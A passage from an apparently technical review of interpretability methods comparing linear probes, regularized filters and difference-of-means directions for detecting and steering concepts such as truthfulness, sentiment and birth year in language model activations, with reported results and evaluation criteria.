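Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, averaged over the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is zero and Σ has an inverse, the formula gives the optimal filter for groups that are normally distributed with the same covariance. As λ grows, the filter turns toward the difference of means. With the toy data and a distractor of variance 1, the formula gives (1 + λ, −1), so increasing λ changes the filter in the same way that increasing unstructured noise did.

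They tested three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on truthfulness and sentiment. A strong push in any direction can disrupt a model, so they compared directions at strengths that changed its predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance of an activation within the groups, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives directions nearer to the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the test at ten depths.

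How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, and no direction was clearly better than the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% larger. But this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from texts that matched the ones they steered.

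They also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. As in the rescaling example, the two kinds of vector transform differently: a steering direction requires the map from the first model to the second, while a probe requires the transpose of the map from the second to the first. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance detection performance, and transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

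Probes can also fail because they put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Such directions could also drive a signal estimator's quality score to zero. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear regressions to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations of Llama-2-7B. Along each principal component of the activations, the regression weight is

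w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the birth year, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny accidental covariance. With a very large penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which is the direction of the pattern.

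To test a direction, they took the activations for one person, replaced the component along that direction with the value for another person, and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved toward the second person's. For comparison, they also trained a direction specifically to succeed at this swap.

| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error after the swap | Angle to the reference |
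|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Regression with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Reference, trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The regression without a penalty had the lowest prediction error on the data it was fitted to, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. A small transformer trained on an artificial task gave similar results, and there the regression without a penalty also predicted better on new data. Swaps in Llama worked best with an intermediate penalty, so the results support moving away from the unpenalized filter, but not all the way to the pattern.

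One possible reason is that the swap uses the same vector to measure the concept and to change it. In the toy data, swapping along (1, 0) copies x₁ from one example to another, including the first example's distractor. A clean swap would measure the concept with the filter and change it along the pattern. Emneby and colleagues did not test this combination.

Results from other models confirm the gap between detection and control, but they do not consistently favor the difference of means:

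- In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference of means separated questions about invented things from questions about real ones perfectly. Steering along it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more, the opposite of the intended effect. The paper concludes that the direction captured differences in the structure of the prompts, which is the problem of correlated concepts in practice.
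- *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicting instructions, such as a request for both JSON and plain text. The direction that best separated the cases reached a steering score of only 0.156, while an average of the weights of several classifiers reached 0.530.
- *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a probe to detect errors that spread through a model's written reasoning. Steering along the probe's weights had no more effect than steering along random directions.

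### Detecting, locating and relying on a concept

These experiments support three different claims about a concept, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the concept | A filter's accuracy on new examples | Does the model use this information? |
| The activations move in this direction when the concept changes | A difference of means from balanced or paired data | Do later layers respond to the movement? |
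| The output relies on the concept | A change in the output when a realistic amount of the concept is added, removed or swapped | Does the same hold for other inputs and layers? |

The gradient's product with a pattern provides evidence for the third claim, but only for small changes. If the output has leveled off, as in the flat-region example for PatternAttribution, this product can be zero even though removing the concept would change the output.

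Steering can succeed even if the model does not normally rely on the concept. A strong push can produce activations that never occur naturally, and the model may respond through connections it does not otherwise use. Emneby and colleagues reduced this risk by swapping in values the model had produced for another person.

Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions, using the difference of means between questions the models could and could not answer. Among wrong answers the models gave inconsistently, the share that turned into "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the change came from disturbing answers that were already unstable.
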